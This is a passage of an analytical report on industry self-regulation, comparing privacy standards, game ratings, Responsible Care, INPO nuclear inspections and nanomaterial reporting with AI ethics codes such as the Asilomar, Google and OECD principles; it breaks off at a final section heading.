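The Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P) was meant to let browsers read websites' privacy policies for their users. A person would need about 244 hours a year to read the policy of every website they visit, even reading each only once, according to Lorrie Cranor's *Necessary but Not Sufficient*. Cranor, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, helped design P3P. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), the web's main standards body, began work on it in 1997, when Congress and the FTC were paying close attention to privacy, and published the first version in 2002.

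The browser requested a file from a website that stated, in standard codes, what data the site collected, why, who received it and how long the site kept it. The browser could then compare the file with the user's preferences and block cookies from sites that did not match. Early proposals also had the browser negotiate with the site on the user's behalf, but the designers dropped this because it was complicated and companies were not interested.

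By 2002, Cranor writes, government pressure had subsided and industry had largely lost interest in P3P. About a third of the most popular websites adopted it anyway, many because of Internet Explorer, then the dominant browser. Microsoft had set the browser to block cookies from third parties, such as advertising networks, unless they came with a "compact policy", a short string of P3P codes.

Internet Explorer accepted any codes, even invented ones, unless they contained a combination on its list of unacceptable ones. It accepted Amazon's single invented code, "AMZN", and "HONK", which Facebook sent at one point. Cranor and her colleagues collected compact policies from 33,139 websites and found errors or inconsistencies in 11,176 of them. Thousands of sites had copied the same faulty policies, which the researchers traced to a Microsoft support page and several blog posts.

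Some companies fairly complained that a compact policy lumped all of a site's data together, so a site that shared only anonymous preferences would appear to share people's contact details too. But a site that posted an honest policy could have its cookies blocked, and it could avoid this without penalty by posting a false one. By June 2012 no regulator had publicly taken action against anyone over a P3P policy. Microsoft later removed P3P from its browsers.

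Enthusiasm for P3P faded along with government pressure, which partly supports the legislative-threat hypothesis. P3P also shows the limits of leverage, because Microsoft could make websites send a policy by withholding something they needed, but nobody with the power to punish them checked whether the policy was true.

### Do Not Track and Global Privacy Control

Unlike P3P, which sent a site's privacy practices to the browser, Do Not Track sent the user's preference to the site. If a user turned the setting on, the browser added the line `DNT: 1` to each request for a page or an advertisement. Sites and advertising companies that received it were meant to stop tracking that person. Firefox and Internet Explorer introduced the setting in 2011, before there was an agreed definition of tracking.

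For *The Promise and Shortcomings of Privacy Multistakeholder Policymaking*, Tene and Hughes (2014) interviewed participants in a W3C group on online tracking and found that the group still had no definition of "tracking" after more than two years. Some participants thought it wrong merely to collect data on what people did online, while others considered the data essential to their business. The W3C's engineers were used to technical problems and had little experience of settling a policy dispute among lawyers and lobbyists.

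In May 2012 Microsoft announced that the next version of Internet Explorer would turn on Do Not Track by default. Advertisers objected that a default setting did not express a user's choice. The decision made compliance much more expensive, because the request would come from almost everyone who used the browser, not only from people who had looked for the setting. In terms of Segerson and Miceli's model, the cost of complying voluntarily rose without a matching rise in the chance of a law. Tene and Hughes think Microsoft's announcement may have ended a process that had already stalled. The W3C closed its Do Not Track group in 2019 because too few sites had adopted the group's work.

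Global Privacy Control, which a coalition of browser makers, publishers and privacy advocates launched in 2020, is technically very similar to Do Not Track. The browser sends the line `Sec-GPC: 1`. The main difference is that California, Colorado, Connecticut and several other states require companies covered by their privacy laws to treat such a signal as a valid refusal. The signal also has a narrower meaning, that the user does not want the site to sell their data or share it for targeted advertising. State laws define these terms, so companies do not have to agree on a definition.

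In 2022 the cosmetics retailer Sephora paid to settle claims by California's attorney general that it had ignored the signal, among other things. From January 2027 California will also require browsers to offer a setting of this kind. Sites that receive the signal can still collect data for their own use, and in states without such a law a company can usually ignore it.

### Video game ratings that outlived the threat

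In December 1993 senators Joseph Lieberman and Herb Kohl held hearings on violent video games such as *Mortal Kombat*. Early in 1994 they introduced a bill to create a federal commission on game ratings, and made clear that the industry could avoid it by creating its own credible rating system. Publishers set up the Entertainment Software Rating Board (ESRB) that year. A publisher sends the board a description of a game's content and footage of the most extreme scenes, and the board's raters choose an age category, such as M for players aged 17 and over. The board can fine a publisher that hides content from it.

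Video game publishers have a commercial reason to submit their games to the Entertainment Software Rating Board. Sony, Nintendo and Microsoft require ratings for games sold on their consoles in the United States, and most large retail chains refuse to stock unrated games. A rating can also cost a publisher a lot of sales. In 2005, after players discovered a hidden sex scene in *Grand Theft Auto: San Andreas*, the board changed the game's rating from M to Adults Only, and major chains stopped selling it.

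The ratings are useful to parents only if shops follow them too. From 2000, the FTC checked this by sending unaccompanied teenagers to buy M-rated games. In the first survey, most succeeded. By the early 2010s, shops turned the great majority away, and they enforced game ratings better than the age labels on film discs and music. This is better evidence of compliance than any of the five privacy programmes produced, because a government agency measured what shops did.

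The threat of legislation may account for part of this improvement. During the 2000s, several states banned the sale of violent games to minors, and senators proposed a federal ban. Courts blocked the state laws, and in 2011 the Supreme Court struck down California's on free-speech grounds, leaving legislators little hope of passing a valid ban. If retailers had acted only from fear of such a law, their enforcement should then have weakened, but an FTC survey published in 2013 found that it had not. The survey came too soon after the ruling to show much about the long run, and many players now download their games instead of buying them in shops.

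The ESRB rating system probably began because of the threat of a law, and it lasted because console makers and retail chains had the leverage to require ratings. Publishers reliably obtain ratings where these companies insist on them. Steam, the largest online shop for PC games, does not require them in the United States, and many of the games it sells have none. The privacy programmes had no equivalent requirement, since a website without a BBBOnline seal could still reach every customer on the internet.

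### The case for self-regulation

Gellman and Dixon, who write as privacy advocates, count any programme that disappeared as a failure by definition. They also exclude TRUSTe, which began in the same period and survived, because it had changed so much that they thought it needed separate treatment. Including it would have improved the survival record but not the compliance record. In 2014 the FTC charged TRUSTe with failing to carry out more than 1,000 of its promised yearly reviews of certified websites between 2006 and 2013, and TRUSTe settled.

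Defenders of self-regulation can point out that a voluntary code need not be as good as an ideal law. Thierer argues that we should compare soft law with the realistic alternative, which is often no governance at all. The usual argument for self-regulation is speed. Listokin (2015) adds, in *Industry Self-Regulation of Consumer Data Privacy and Security*, that a well-run industry body can help customers tell careful companies from careless ones. The game ratings support the defenders' case. American courts would not let states ban the sale of violent games to minors, so the ratings gave parents a working system that no legislature could have imposed.

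Listokin also tested whether self-regulation improved privacy, using about 10,000 of the most visited websites. Members of the Digital Advertising Alliance performed no better than other sites. She found some evidence that certified sites later did worse than similar uncertified sites, but this depended on the measure of privacy. Google partly funded the research, which makes the unfavourable result more credible. But only about 1 percent of the sites belonged to the alliance, so the study could easily have missed a small benefit of membership.

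Thierer's comparison is also harder to make if the code itself prevented the law. Gellman and Dixon think this happened in privacy, where weak programmes were enough to hold off regulators until political interest moved elsewhere. Congress passed no general privacy law in the decade after most of the programmes collapsed, which gives some support to Thierer because little self-regulation was left to point to. But the companies that had paid for the programmes could still lobby against a law. California passed a general consumer privacy law in 2018, after a property developer gathered enough signatures to put a stricter version to the voters. He withdrew it once the legislature acted.

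## Inspection and penalties in nuclear power, chemicals and nanotechnology

Most American privacy programmes of the late 1990s had no working system for checking their members, and most collapsed. A common explanation is that an industry programme changes what companies do only if someone inspects the members and can punish those that fall short. Two American programmes that began after disasters help test this. The nuclear industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979 and gave it inspectors. The chemical industry started Responsible Care ten years later and at first let companies assess themselves. Both programmes still exist, so we can learn more about compliance than about survival by comparing them.

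### Why a bad company might join a good programme

Adverse selection occurs when an offer mainly attracts the people its makers least want. For example, if a health insurer charges everyone the same price, those most likely to fall ill have the most reason to buy. Similarly, a company with a poor record may join an industry programme to look like the other members, because customers and regulators can see that it belongs but often can't see how it behaves. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, call this a "smoke screen". Moral hazard is a separate problem, in which a company makes less effort once membership protects it from criticism.

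Suppose the reputation a company gains from membership is worth 20, whether or not it follows the code. Following the code costs a clean company 5 and a dirty one 50. Without inspection, both join, and the dirty company ignores the code and keeps the 20. Suppose instead that inspectors catch half of the members that ignore the code and the penalty is 60, so ignoring it costs 30 on average. The dirty company would lose 10 if it joined and ignored the code, or 30 if it joined and followed it, so it stays out. The clean company still joins and gains 15.

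In this example, inspection has protected the programme's reputation, but the dirty company pollutes as much as before. The company would change its behaviour only if the expected penalty for cheating exceeded 50 and staying out of the programme cost it more than 30.

Trade associations find both conditions hard to meet. Lenox (2003), in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities*, points out that competition law stops companies from jointly boycotting a rival and that fines would probably worry the competition authorities too. A company can also leave the association if it objects to a penalty.

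### Responsible Care

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American public largely blamed the whole chemical industry, and the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, now the American Chemistry Council, responded with Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership. The programme had ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices between them.

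The codes specified what procedures companies should have, but not what results they should achieve. For example, the pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without giving an amount, so a company could arguably comply by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. A board member of the association described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it had not expelled any.

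King and Lenox tested whether members cut their pollution faster than other chemical companies. They used the Toxic Release Inventory, a public register where American factories must report their releases of listed chemicals. Their sample covered 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of the companies belonged to the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but they were large and had about a third of the facilities.

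Comparing raw emissions would have been unfair to big factories and to makers of inherently dirty products, so they built a relative measure:

1. They weighted each of 246 chemicals by its toxicity, using the size of accidental spill that triggers emergency action under federal law. The threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so one pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol.
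2. For each year and each narrow branch of the industry, they estimated the emissions to expect from a facility with s employees, using the formula E* = α + β₁s + β₂s².
3. They subtracted this estimate from the facility's actual emissions and standardised the difference. A positive score meant that the facility was dirtier than others of its size and type.
4. They averaged the scores of each company's facilities, giving larger ones more weight, and measured how much the average fell from one year to the next.

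Members were dirtier than non-members in the same branches of the industry, and they also tended to operate in dirtier branches. Their relative emissions then improved more slowly than non-members' did. The industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, but non-members improved faster after 1990 while members continued at about their old pace.

The evidence for adverse selection is weaker than it looks. Every member of the association had to adopt the programme, and many presumably belonged before it existed, so they can't have joined to hide poor performance behind it. King and Lenox found no sign that dirty companies rushed to join later or that clean ones left. They also suggest that members may have reported their emissions more carefully than non-members, which would make members look dirtier.

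The finding that members improved more slowly is also uncertain. When King and Lenox compared each company only with itself, to remove fixed differences between companies, the effect of membership was no longer statistically significant. This comparison depends on the few companies that joined or left during the period, so it could easily miss a real effect in either direction.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, tried to solve this problem by looking at a company's other plants. If New Jersey regulators press Dow Chemical to clean up a plant there, Dow has more reason to join Responsible Care, which would make all its plants members. But that pressure should not directly change emissions at a Dow plant in Louisiana. Differences in emissions at plants like the one in Louisiana can therefore reveal the programme's effect, provided the company does not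 spread cleaner technology from one plant to another. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger estimated that between 1988 and 2001 membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16 percent relative to similar plants outside the programme.

Accidents are an important exception. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) used a similar method on 2,963 plants over the same years, and Li and Khanna's *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* lists it among the studies that found an improvement. One plausible reason is that an explosion destroys the company's own equipment and injures its own workers, whereas most of the harm from routine pollution falls on other people. Companies may have used the programme's safety advice, even without an inspector, because it saved them money.

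### What outside auditors added

The association began to require outside certification in 2005, and members had until the end of 2007 to complete their first audits. Accredited firms visit a company's headquarters and a sample of its facilities, and the company must renew its certificate every three years. The auditors check that the company has a system for setting environmental goals and tracking progress towards them, but they don't require any particular level of emissions.

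When the association announced this change in 2002, the law already covered most of what was in the original codes. *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013) cites an estimate that government rules covered 75 percent of the programme's activities by then, up from 13 percent in 1988.

In the published version of that study, Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and compared members with non-members before and after certification became compulsory. Certification had no discernible average effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant average effect on accidents either, in a sample of 1,136 facilities. Some plants may still have improved, but these averages give little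 support to the idea that the program had failed for lack of auditors.

Responsible Care has nevertheless run for more than 35 years, and nearly 1,200 facilities undergo outside audits, according to the American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2024). The council also reports large cuts in some pollutants since 2017, such as 45 percent for sulphur oxides, but does not compare them with results at companies outside the programme.

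The programme may have lasted so long partly because it protected companies from the effects of each other's accidents. Barnett and King's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* found that an accident at one chemical company did more harm to other companies after a major industry crisis, and less once the programme existed. If investors and the public became less likely to blame the whole industry for one company's mistake, members had a reason to keep paying for the programme even if it did not reduce their emissions.

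### How INPO inspects a nuclear plant

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Few people outside the plant received more than a tiny dose of radiation, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, stopped issuing operating licences for about a year and imposed expensive new requirements on every plant, including those with good records. Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) takes its title from the fact that a careful operator could lose its business because of a careless one hundreds of miles away. Each operator therefore had a reason to want the others inspected.

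The operators founded INPO before the end of the year. Proposals for an AI industry body often take it as a model. INPO describes its methods in a chapter of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026). Every company licensed to run or build an American nuclear power plant has always been a member, and there are now 22. INPO has a budget of about $110 million, mostly from members' dues, and around 375 staff, some on loan from the industry.

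INPO inspects each plant about every two years. Full reviews, which follow the rules of its international counterpart, have traditionally used teams of 18 to 25 people, and smaller teams visit in between. The teams include engineers and operators from other companies. They watch maintenance work, examine equipment and training, and test how control-room crews handle emergencies on a simulator. The visit produces a list of problems and an overall rating from 1 (best) to 5. The team reports the results to the company's chief executive in person, and INPO later checks whether the company has fixed the problems.

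The public does not see the ratings. INPO argues that plant staff would speak less frankly if outsiders could read the reports, and members are not allowed to share them. In 1992 a federal appeals court allowed the NRC to withhold INPO reports from a group founded by Ralph Nader, partly because INPO had supplied them voluntarily. For years, however, INPO's president showed each company's latest ratings, by name, at a closed annual meeting of chief executives. This embarrassed the heads of poorly rated companies in front of other executives whose businesses they were endangering.

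If a company ignores INPO's findings, INPO goes first to the chief executive and then to the board of directors, and can finally suspend the company's membership. INPO does not lobby for nuclear power, whereas the chemical association was founded to protect its members from harmful regulation.

### The insurer and the regulator

INPO's evaluations also affect what each operator pays for insurance. Its members have told it to send its evaluation reports to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), an insurer that the operators own together. NEIL covers essentially all the property of American nuclear utilities, according to *A.M. Best Affirms NEIL's Financial Strength and Issuer Credit Ratings* (2020), so an operator would struggle to find another insurer.

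NEIL also gives operators a financial stake in each other's safety. After heavy losses, it can charge every member an extra ten times its yearly premium, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *AM Best Affirms Credit Ratings of Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited*. A separate federal law requires the owners of all reactors to help compensate the public after an accident at any one of them, with a maximum contribution of more than $150 million per reactor. Nuclear operators therefore depend on each other partly through contracts and law, whereas chemical companies did so mostly through their shared reputation.

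The NRC has its own inspectors and can shut a plant down. King and Lenox describe its role with Rees's phrase, a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". If INPO discovers that a plant has broken federal rules, it tells the operator to report the violation and makes sure that someone does. King and Lenox write that INPO had also twice chosen to show the NRC its assessment of a plant, and that in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown.

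The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how much INPO depended on the regulator. INPO had criticised the plant for years with little effect. In March 1987 the NRC closed it after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. The following January, INPO's president told the owner's directors that the company's management was to blame, and its two most senior executives soon left. INPO's criticism was detailed and apparently correct from the start, but the company took it seriously only when it could not reopen the plant.

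### Did INPO make nuclear plants safer?

American reactors produced less than 60 percent of their possible output in 1980 and have produced about 90 percent since the early 2000s. INPO reports that unplanned shutdowns have become much rarer and workers' radiation doses and industrial accidents are close to their lowest levels ever. Output is a rough guide to safety. A badly maintained plant breaks down more often, which lowers its output, but an operator can also raise output by postponing repairs.

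The record also has serious gaps. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten a deep cavity in the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The damage had developed over several years, and inspectors from both INPO and the NRC had missed it. Emergency shutdowns increased in late 2023 and early 2024 after two years of record lows.

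Even if the improvement in safety is real, nobody can say how much of it INPO caused. King and Lenox could compare members of Responsible Care with other chemical companies, but every nuclear operator joined INPO, which leaves no comparison group. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger mention this difficulty with programmes that nearly all companies adopt at once. The NRC also tightened its rules on training, equipment and emergency planning after 1979, just as INPO was starting work. From the late 1990s, many plants began to sell their power in competitive markets, where every day offline cost the owner money. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020) credits the utilities, the NRC, INPO and a change in regulatory method. The institute is the industry's trade association, so it presumably had an interest in giving self-regulation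 more of the credit.

If INPO published its ratings, researchers could partly test its inspections by checking whether plants with poor ratings later improved faster than similar plants rated just above them. Confidentiality may help the inspectors, but it also prevents outsiders from finding out how well the inspections work.

### Voluntary reporting of nanomaterials

Engineered nanomaterials contain particles or structures roughly 1 to 100 nanometres across, thousands of times thinner than a sheet of paper. Familiar substances can behave differently at this size. In the early 2000s, regulators did not know which nanomaterials companies were making or whether those materials were toxic. Britain and the United States both began by asking companies to volunteer this information.

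The British environment department ran its scheme from September 2006 to September 2008. It asked companies and researchers for information they already had on a material's properties, uses and hazards, and on how they controlled the risks. It received about a dozen submissions, some from universities.

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) opened a similar programme in January 2008. In the basic part, the EPA asked companies for existing information. In the second part, it asked them to help plan and carry out new tests. By December 2008, 29 companies and associations had reported on 123 materials, but only four had volunteered for the testing. The EPA estimated that about 90 percent of the nanomaterials likely to be on the market had not been reported. Many of the reports contained little information about toxicity or workers' exposure. The programme ended in December 2009.

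A company had little reason to take part in either scheme. Reporting took staff time, might reveal a trade secret and could draw attention to a hazard, while a company that stayed silent faced no penalty. Membership also did little for a company's reputation, since few customers had heard of the schemes. Most companies, good or bad, stayed away, so adverse selection was not the main problem.

Compulsory rules slowly replaced the American scheme. The EPA first used its existing powers over new chemicals to set conditions for particular materials, such as carbon nanotubes. A rule that took effect in 2017 then required companies to submit a one-time report of what they knew about the nanomaterials they made or processed. Britain did not create its own compulsory register. From 2020 the European Union's chemicals law required specific data on nanomaterials, and Britain kept these requirements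 when it left the EU's system.

France made yearly reporting of nanomaterials compulsory in 2013, with only a modest fine for failing to report, and hundreds of companies filed in the first year. The French register also covers distributors and some old bulk products, such as the carbon black in tyres, so its numbers are not directly comparable with the British ones. But this broader coverage probably doesn't explain the whole gap between a dozen British reports and several hundred French ones.

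### Inspection, penalties or a shared fate?

Inspection alone does not seem to be enough, since outside audits had no measurable effect on the average member of Responsible Care. But those audits were a weak kind of inspection. The auditors looked for a management system, while INPO's teams watch people run the plant and rate it. Nobody has tested INPO-style inspection in an industry without an insurer or a strong regulator behind it, although Peach Bottom's long resistance to INPO's criticism suggests it might not be enough either.

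Fear of each other's accidents explains why companies set up a programme better than it explains why they obey it. After Bhopal, chemical companies had good reason for this fear, but each was still tempted to free-ride on the others' efforts. Nuclear operators faced the same temptation, but there were few of them, so they could watch each other more easily. In INPO's early years, most were also regulated monopolies that did not compete for customers.

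The threat of expulsion probably mattered little in either nuclear power or chemicals. Nuclear operators had more to fear from an insurer that could charge them more and a regulator that could close their plants. Both could learn what INPO had found, and an operator could not escape them by leaving INPO. Staying out was expensive for a nuclear operator, but not for the dirty company in the numerical example. The EPA could punish chemical companies for breaking pollution laws, but it did not enforce the Responsible Care codes.

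Of the four features, a regulator in the background has the best support, though much of the evidence comes from one industry with few companies and a very unusual hazard. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, Andrew King similarly writes that effective programmes draw on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation, and that impartial checks also appear to be necessary. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which investigated the 2010 spill, concluded in *Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter of its 2011 report, that offshore drillers would not reduce the risk of accidents enough without effective government oversight, but that oversight alone could not reduce it as far as possible. The commission held up INPO as an example for the oil industry, according to the Oil & Gas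 Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation*. The industry created a safety centre in 2011, but placed it inside the American Petroleum Institute, its main lobbying group.

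## Competing codes and the need for a steward in AI ethics

INPO and Responsible Care had no serious rivals in their industries. In AI ethics, by contrast, governments, companies, universities and campaign groups published hundreds of sets of principles between 2016 and 2019, many of them nearly interchangeable. A few are still in use, perhaps because they had a strong steward with members, a budget and a regular cycle of revision.

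When many codes have much the same content, a company or legislature has little reason to choose one for its wording and is better off with the one that others are likely to use. A steward's members give a code its first users, its budget pays staff to promote and explain the code, and its revisions keep the code current with the technology. Tech Policy Press' *Three Strategies for Responsible AI Practitioners to Avoid Zombie Policies* similarly advises company staff to find resources for upkeep first and then review AI policies every quarter or half-year. If this explanation is right, even well-written codes should fall out of use when nobody maintains them.

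### The wave of AI principles

Anna Jobin and colleagues compared more than 80 AI ethics documents in 2019. *Mapping AI Ethics* (Gornet, Delarue and colleagues, 2024) recounts that five principles appeared in more than half of them: transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy. Some of this agreement was only in wording, since authors in Europe and China may mean different things by "fairness" or "privacy".

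Few AI ethics codes explained how anyone would check compliance. *Ethical AI guidelines* describes an inventory of 83 documents compiled by AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin non-profit. AlgorithmWatch classed 21 of them as binding, but 18 of those came with no information about oversight. It writes that industry led most of the initiatives, though by its own count companies and industry associations produced only 28 of the 83 documents.

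*Technology as uncharted territory* (2024) cites research showing that the publication of AI ethics principles peaked around 2018, after which scholars and regulators quickly lost interest. Companies continued to adopt principles, sometimes because investors asked them to. The World Benchmarking Alliance's *Plugging the AI Transparency Gap* (2025) reports that 52 of 76 companies responded in some way to its investor campaign, and that more of them disclosed principles as the campaign went on. But the number of codes is still a problem for companies. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) reports that firms are unsure which principles, frameworks and standards they should comply with.

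### What the database of 634 programmes measured

The largest catalogue of these efforts is Arizona State University's database of 634 programmes, which runs to the end of 2019. Marchant and Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez, who led the project, described each programme with 14 variables, such as type and country of origin, and labelled its text using a list of 93 themes and sub-themes. The OECD's AI principles, for example, cover 10 themes and 18 sub-themes, according to *Soft law 2.0*. About 79 percent of the programmes were principles, recommendations or strategies, and only 16 of the 634 were certification schemes or similar voluntary programmes.

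Brookings' *How soft law is used in AI governance* reports that about 90 percent of the programmes dated from 2017 to 2019. Only about 30 percent publicly mentioned any mechanism for enforcement or implementation, which could be as little as staff training or an internal committee. Gutierrez told Carnegie Council (2021) that the team searched mainly for programmes in English and used machine translation for others it came across. The Charles Koch Foundation, which generally favours light regulation, paid $460,000 for the project, according to Arizona State University's *Advancing Soft Law Governance for Artificial Intelligence*. But the finding that most soft law has no visible enforcement makes it look weaker as an alternative to regulation.

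The database records how programmes were designed but not whether they survived, and Gutierrez and Marchant call it a "snapshot" in *Procurement in AI Soft Law Governance Programs*. A programme that had a committee and a budget in 2019 might have closed a year later. Researchers could test the stewardship explanation by checking who still maintains each of the 634 programmes, but nobody appears to have published such a study.

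The nearest substitute is a by-product of work by Gornet and colleagues, who tried to collect 730 documents listed in earlier surveys and repositories but could not access 53 of them, about 7 percent. Some of the 53 were behind paywalls or in formats their software could not collect, so the share that had vanished was smaller. This is a low rate of loss, but a document can stay online for years after everyone who wrote it has moved on to other work.

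### The Asilomar AI Principles

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, held a conference at the Californian centre where biologists had met in 1975. The organisers kept the 23 principles that at least 90 percent of participants supported. Two of these were that developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety, and that an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons should be avoided. Thousands of people signed the principles, including Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind.

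California's legislature endorsed the principles in a 2018 resolution that imposed no duties. In March 2023 the institute quoted one of them in an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful systems for six months. The letter complained that the laboratories were not planning with the care the principle called for. The institute has since campaigned through new statements, including a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, and has not revised the 2017 text.

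The Asilomar AI Principles survive but have little traceable influence. Their signatories were not members with duties or votes, and the Future of Life Institute, which published the principles, set up no procedure for revising them. No funder or regulator took them up the way NIH took up the biologists' 1975 statement. Lack of money doesn't explain their limited influence, because the institute is wealthy and has a permanent staff.

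### Google's weapons pledge

Google wrote its AI principles after a dispute with its staff over Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for which it was developing AI to analyse drone footage. *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018) reports that thousands of employees signed a petition against the project in April 2018 and dozens resigned the following month. In June Google published seven objectives, such as avoiding unfair bias, and named four kinds of application it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". It called the principles "concrete standards", but said it would keep working with the military in areas such as cybersecurity and training.

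The ban on weapons work was unusual. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) found that most published principles either omitted the subject or did not ban such work. The ban may also have lost Google some business. In October 2018 the company withdrew from bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure that the work would fit its principles. It also lacked some of the required security approvals, so it might have withdrawn even without the principles.

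The list was still on Google's website on 30 January 2025 (VICE, 2025), but the company removed it within days. Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior vice president, explained in Google's *Responsible AI* that AI had become a general-purpose technology, that countries were competing to lead in it, and that democracies should win. The new principles promise "appropriate human oversight" and respect for international law (Jersey Evening Post, *Google drops pledge on not using AI for weapons*, 2025). Google now judges each project by whether its benefits substantially outweigh its risks. The 2018 text applied a similar test to technologies that might cause general harm, but it ruled out weapons altogether.

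EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the US Department of War (the Pentagon) named Google as one of eight companies with agreements on the use of AI in classified networks. Biddle (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, resigned over the company's military contracts. Turner writes in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* that Hassabis insisted the principles "haven't changed". This is hard to reconcile with the deletion, unless Hassabis meant the principles as they have stood since 2025. Google (2026) still says in its yearly report that the principles guide its work.

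Google has almost everything that a steward needs under the hypothesis. It has staff and money, it has reported on its AI work every year since 2019, and it revises the text. But it has no outside members who could object to a revision, and in 2025 it revised the text to drop the promise that had become most expensive to keep. Marchant anticipated this difficulty in a 2021 article for Carnegie Council, where he wrote that AI would require companies to follow guidelines that hurt their profits. The same difficulty arises with the safety frameworks that AI companies write for themselves.

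It is also unclear how much the rest of Google's principles affects its products. *Do Chatbots Walk the Talk of Responsible AI?* (2025) examined the websites of Google, OpenAI, DeepSeek and xAI. Google described responsible AI most broadly, but none of the four companies explained how such commitments shaped its chatbot or named the people accountable for them. Their internal practices could be better than the websites suggest.

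### The OECD AI Principles

The OECD's members adopted their AI principles in May 2019, and six other countries joined them, for a total of 42. AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) pointed to the OECD's privacy guidelines as a reason to expect influence on national laws. The text, OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), contains five principles and five recommendations to governments. The principles cover:

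- inclusive growth and well-being
- human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy
- transparency and explainability
- robustness, security and safety
- accountability

A month later the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies that includes China and Russia, welcomed principles drawn from the same text. Spokes.wiki's *OECD AI Principles* counted 47 adherents in June 2026, including the European Union.

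The OECD has put more work into upkeep than the Future of Life Institute or most of the bodies in the Arizona database. In 2020 it launched a network of experts to advise on national AI policies and an online observatory to track them, and in 2022 it created a working party of government officials for AI. It also publishes companies' answers, including Google's, to a questionnaire on how they manage AI risks. The working party must report on the principles within five years of each revision and at least every ten years after that.

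The OECD has revised its AI principles twice. In November 2023 it changed the definition of an AI system. The 2019 version described a machine-based system that pursues "human-defined objectives". The new one allows for "explicit or implicit" objectives and adds "content" to the list of outputs, so it plainly covers systems that generate text and images. In May 2024 the OECD added passages on misinformation, misuse and environmental sustainability. It also asked for ways to override, repair or safely retire a system that risks causing undue harm.

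Legislators have widely copied the OECD's definition of AI. An American statute on AI research, enacted in January 2021, has nearly the same wording as the 2019 version. The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, a broad law the EU adopted in 2024, defined AI by a list of programming techniques. Negotiators replaced this with a definition very close to the OECD's 2023 version, including the phrase "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". Colorado's AI law and the Council of Europe's AI treaty, both from 2024, use similar wording. The OECD writes that it saw a "window of opportunity" to update the definition in 2023. The reason was probably the EU negotiations, which ended in a political agreement that December.

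### Ethics washing

Critics call it "ethics washing" when organisations publish principles to look responsible and deflect regulation. *Trustworthy AI in practice* (2024) reports this charge and a related one, that companies use high-level policies to turn a social issue into a purely technical one. The philosopher Luciano Floridi lists five such abuses, which EngageMedia's *Problems in putting principles into practice* summarises. One is "ethics shopping", in which an organisation picks the principles that suit what it already does, and hundreds of competing codes make this easy.

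There is some evidence for the charge. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* found that principles written by industry left out AI regulation and AI's effects on jobs. Companies may have seen these as matters for governments, so the omission does not prove a motive. Marchant, who supports soft law, concedes much of the criticism. He told Carnegie Council that companies had earned the public's distrust, and that a firm could not regain trust by announcing its own principles.

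If companies published principles to prevent regulation, they did not succeed in Europe, where the Commission proposed the AI Act less than three years after Google published its AI principles. The United States still has no comparable federal law, but Congress has not passed a general privacy law either, and it might not have regulated AI even if companies had published no principles.

Defenders reply that the principles supplied terms for later law. According to *Building the ethical AI framework of the future* (2026), early work on fairness, accountability, transparency and privacy informed the OECD's principles, the AI Act and a 2021 recommendation from UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency. The paper does not trace how this happened, but one link appears in the AI Act's preamble, which refers to seven principles from an expert group that the Commission appointed in 2018. The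 charge and the reply can both be true, since a company may publish principles to delay a law and still supply some of its terms.

### Steward, governments or low demands?

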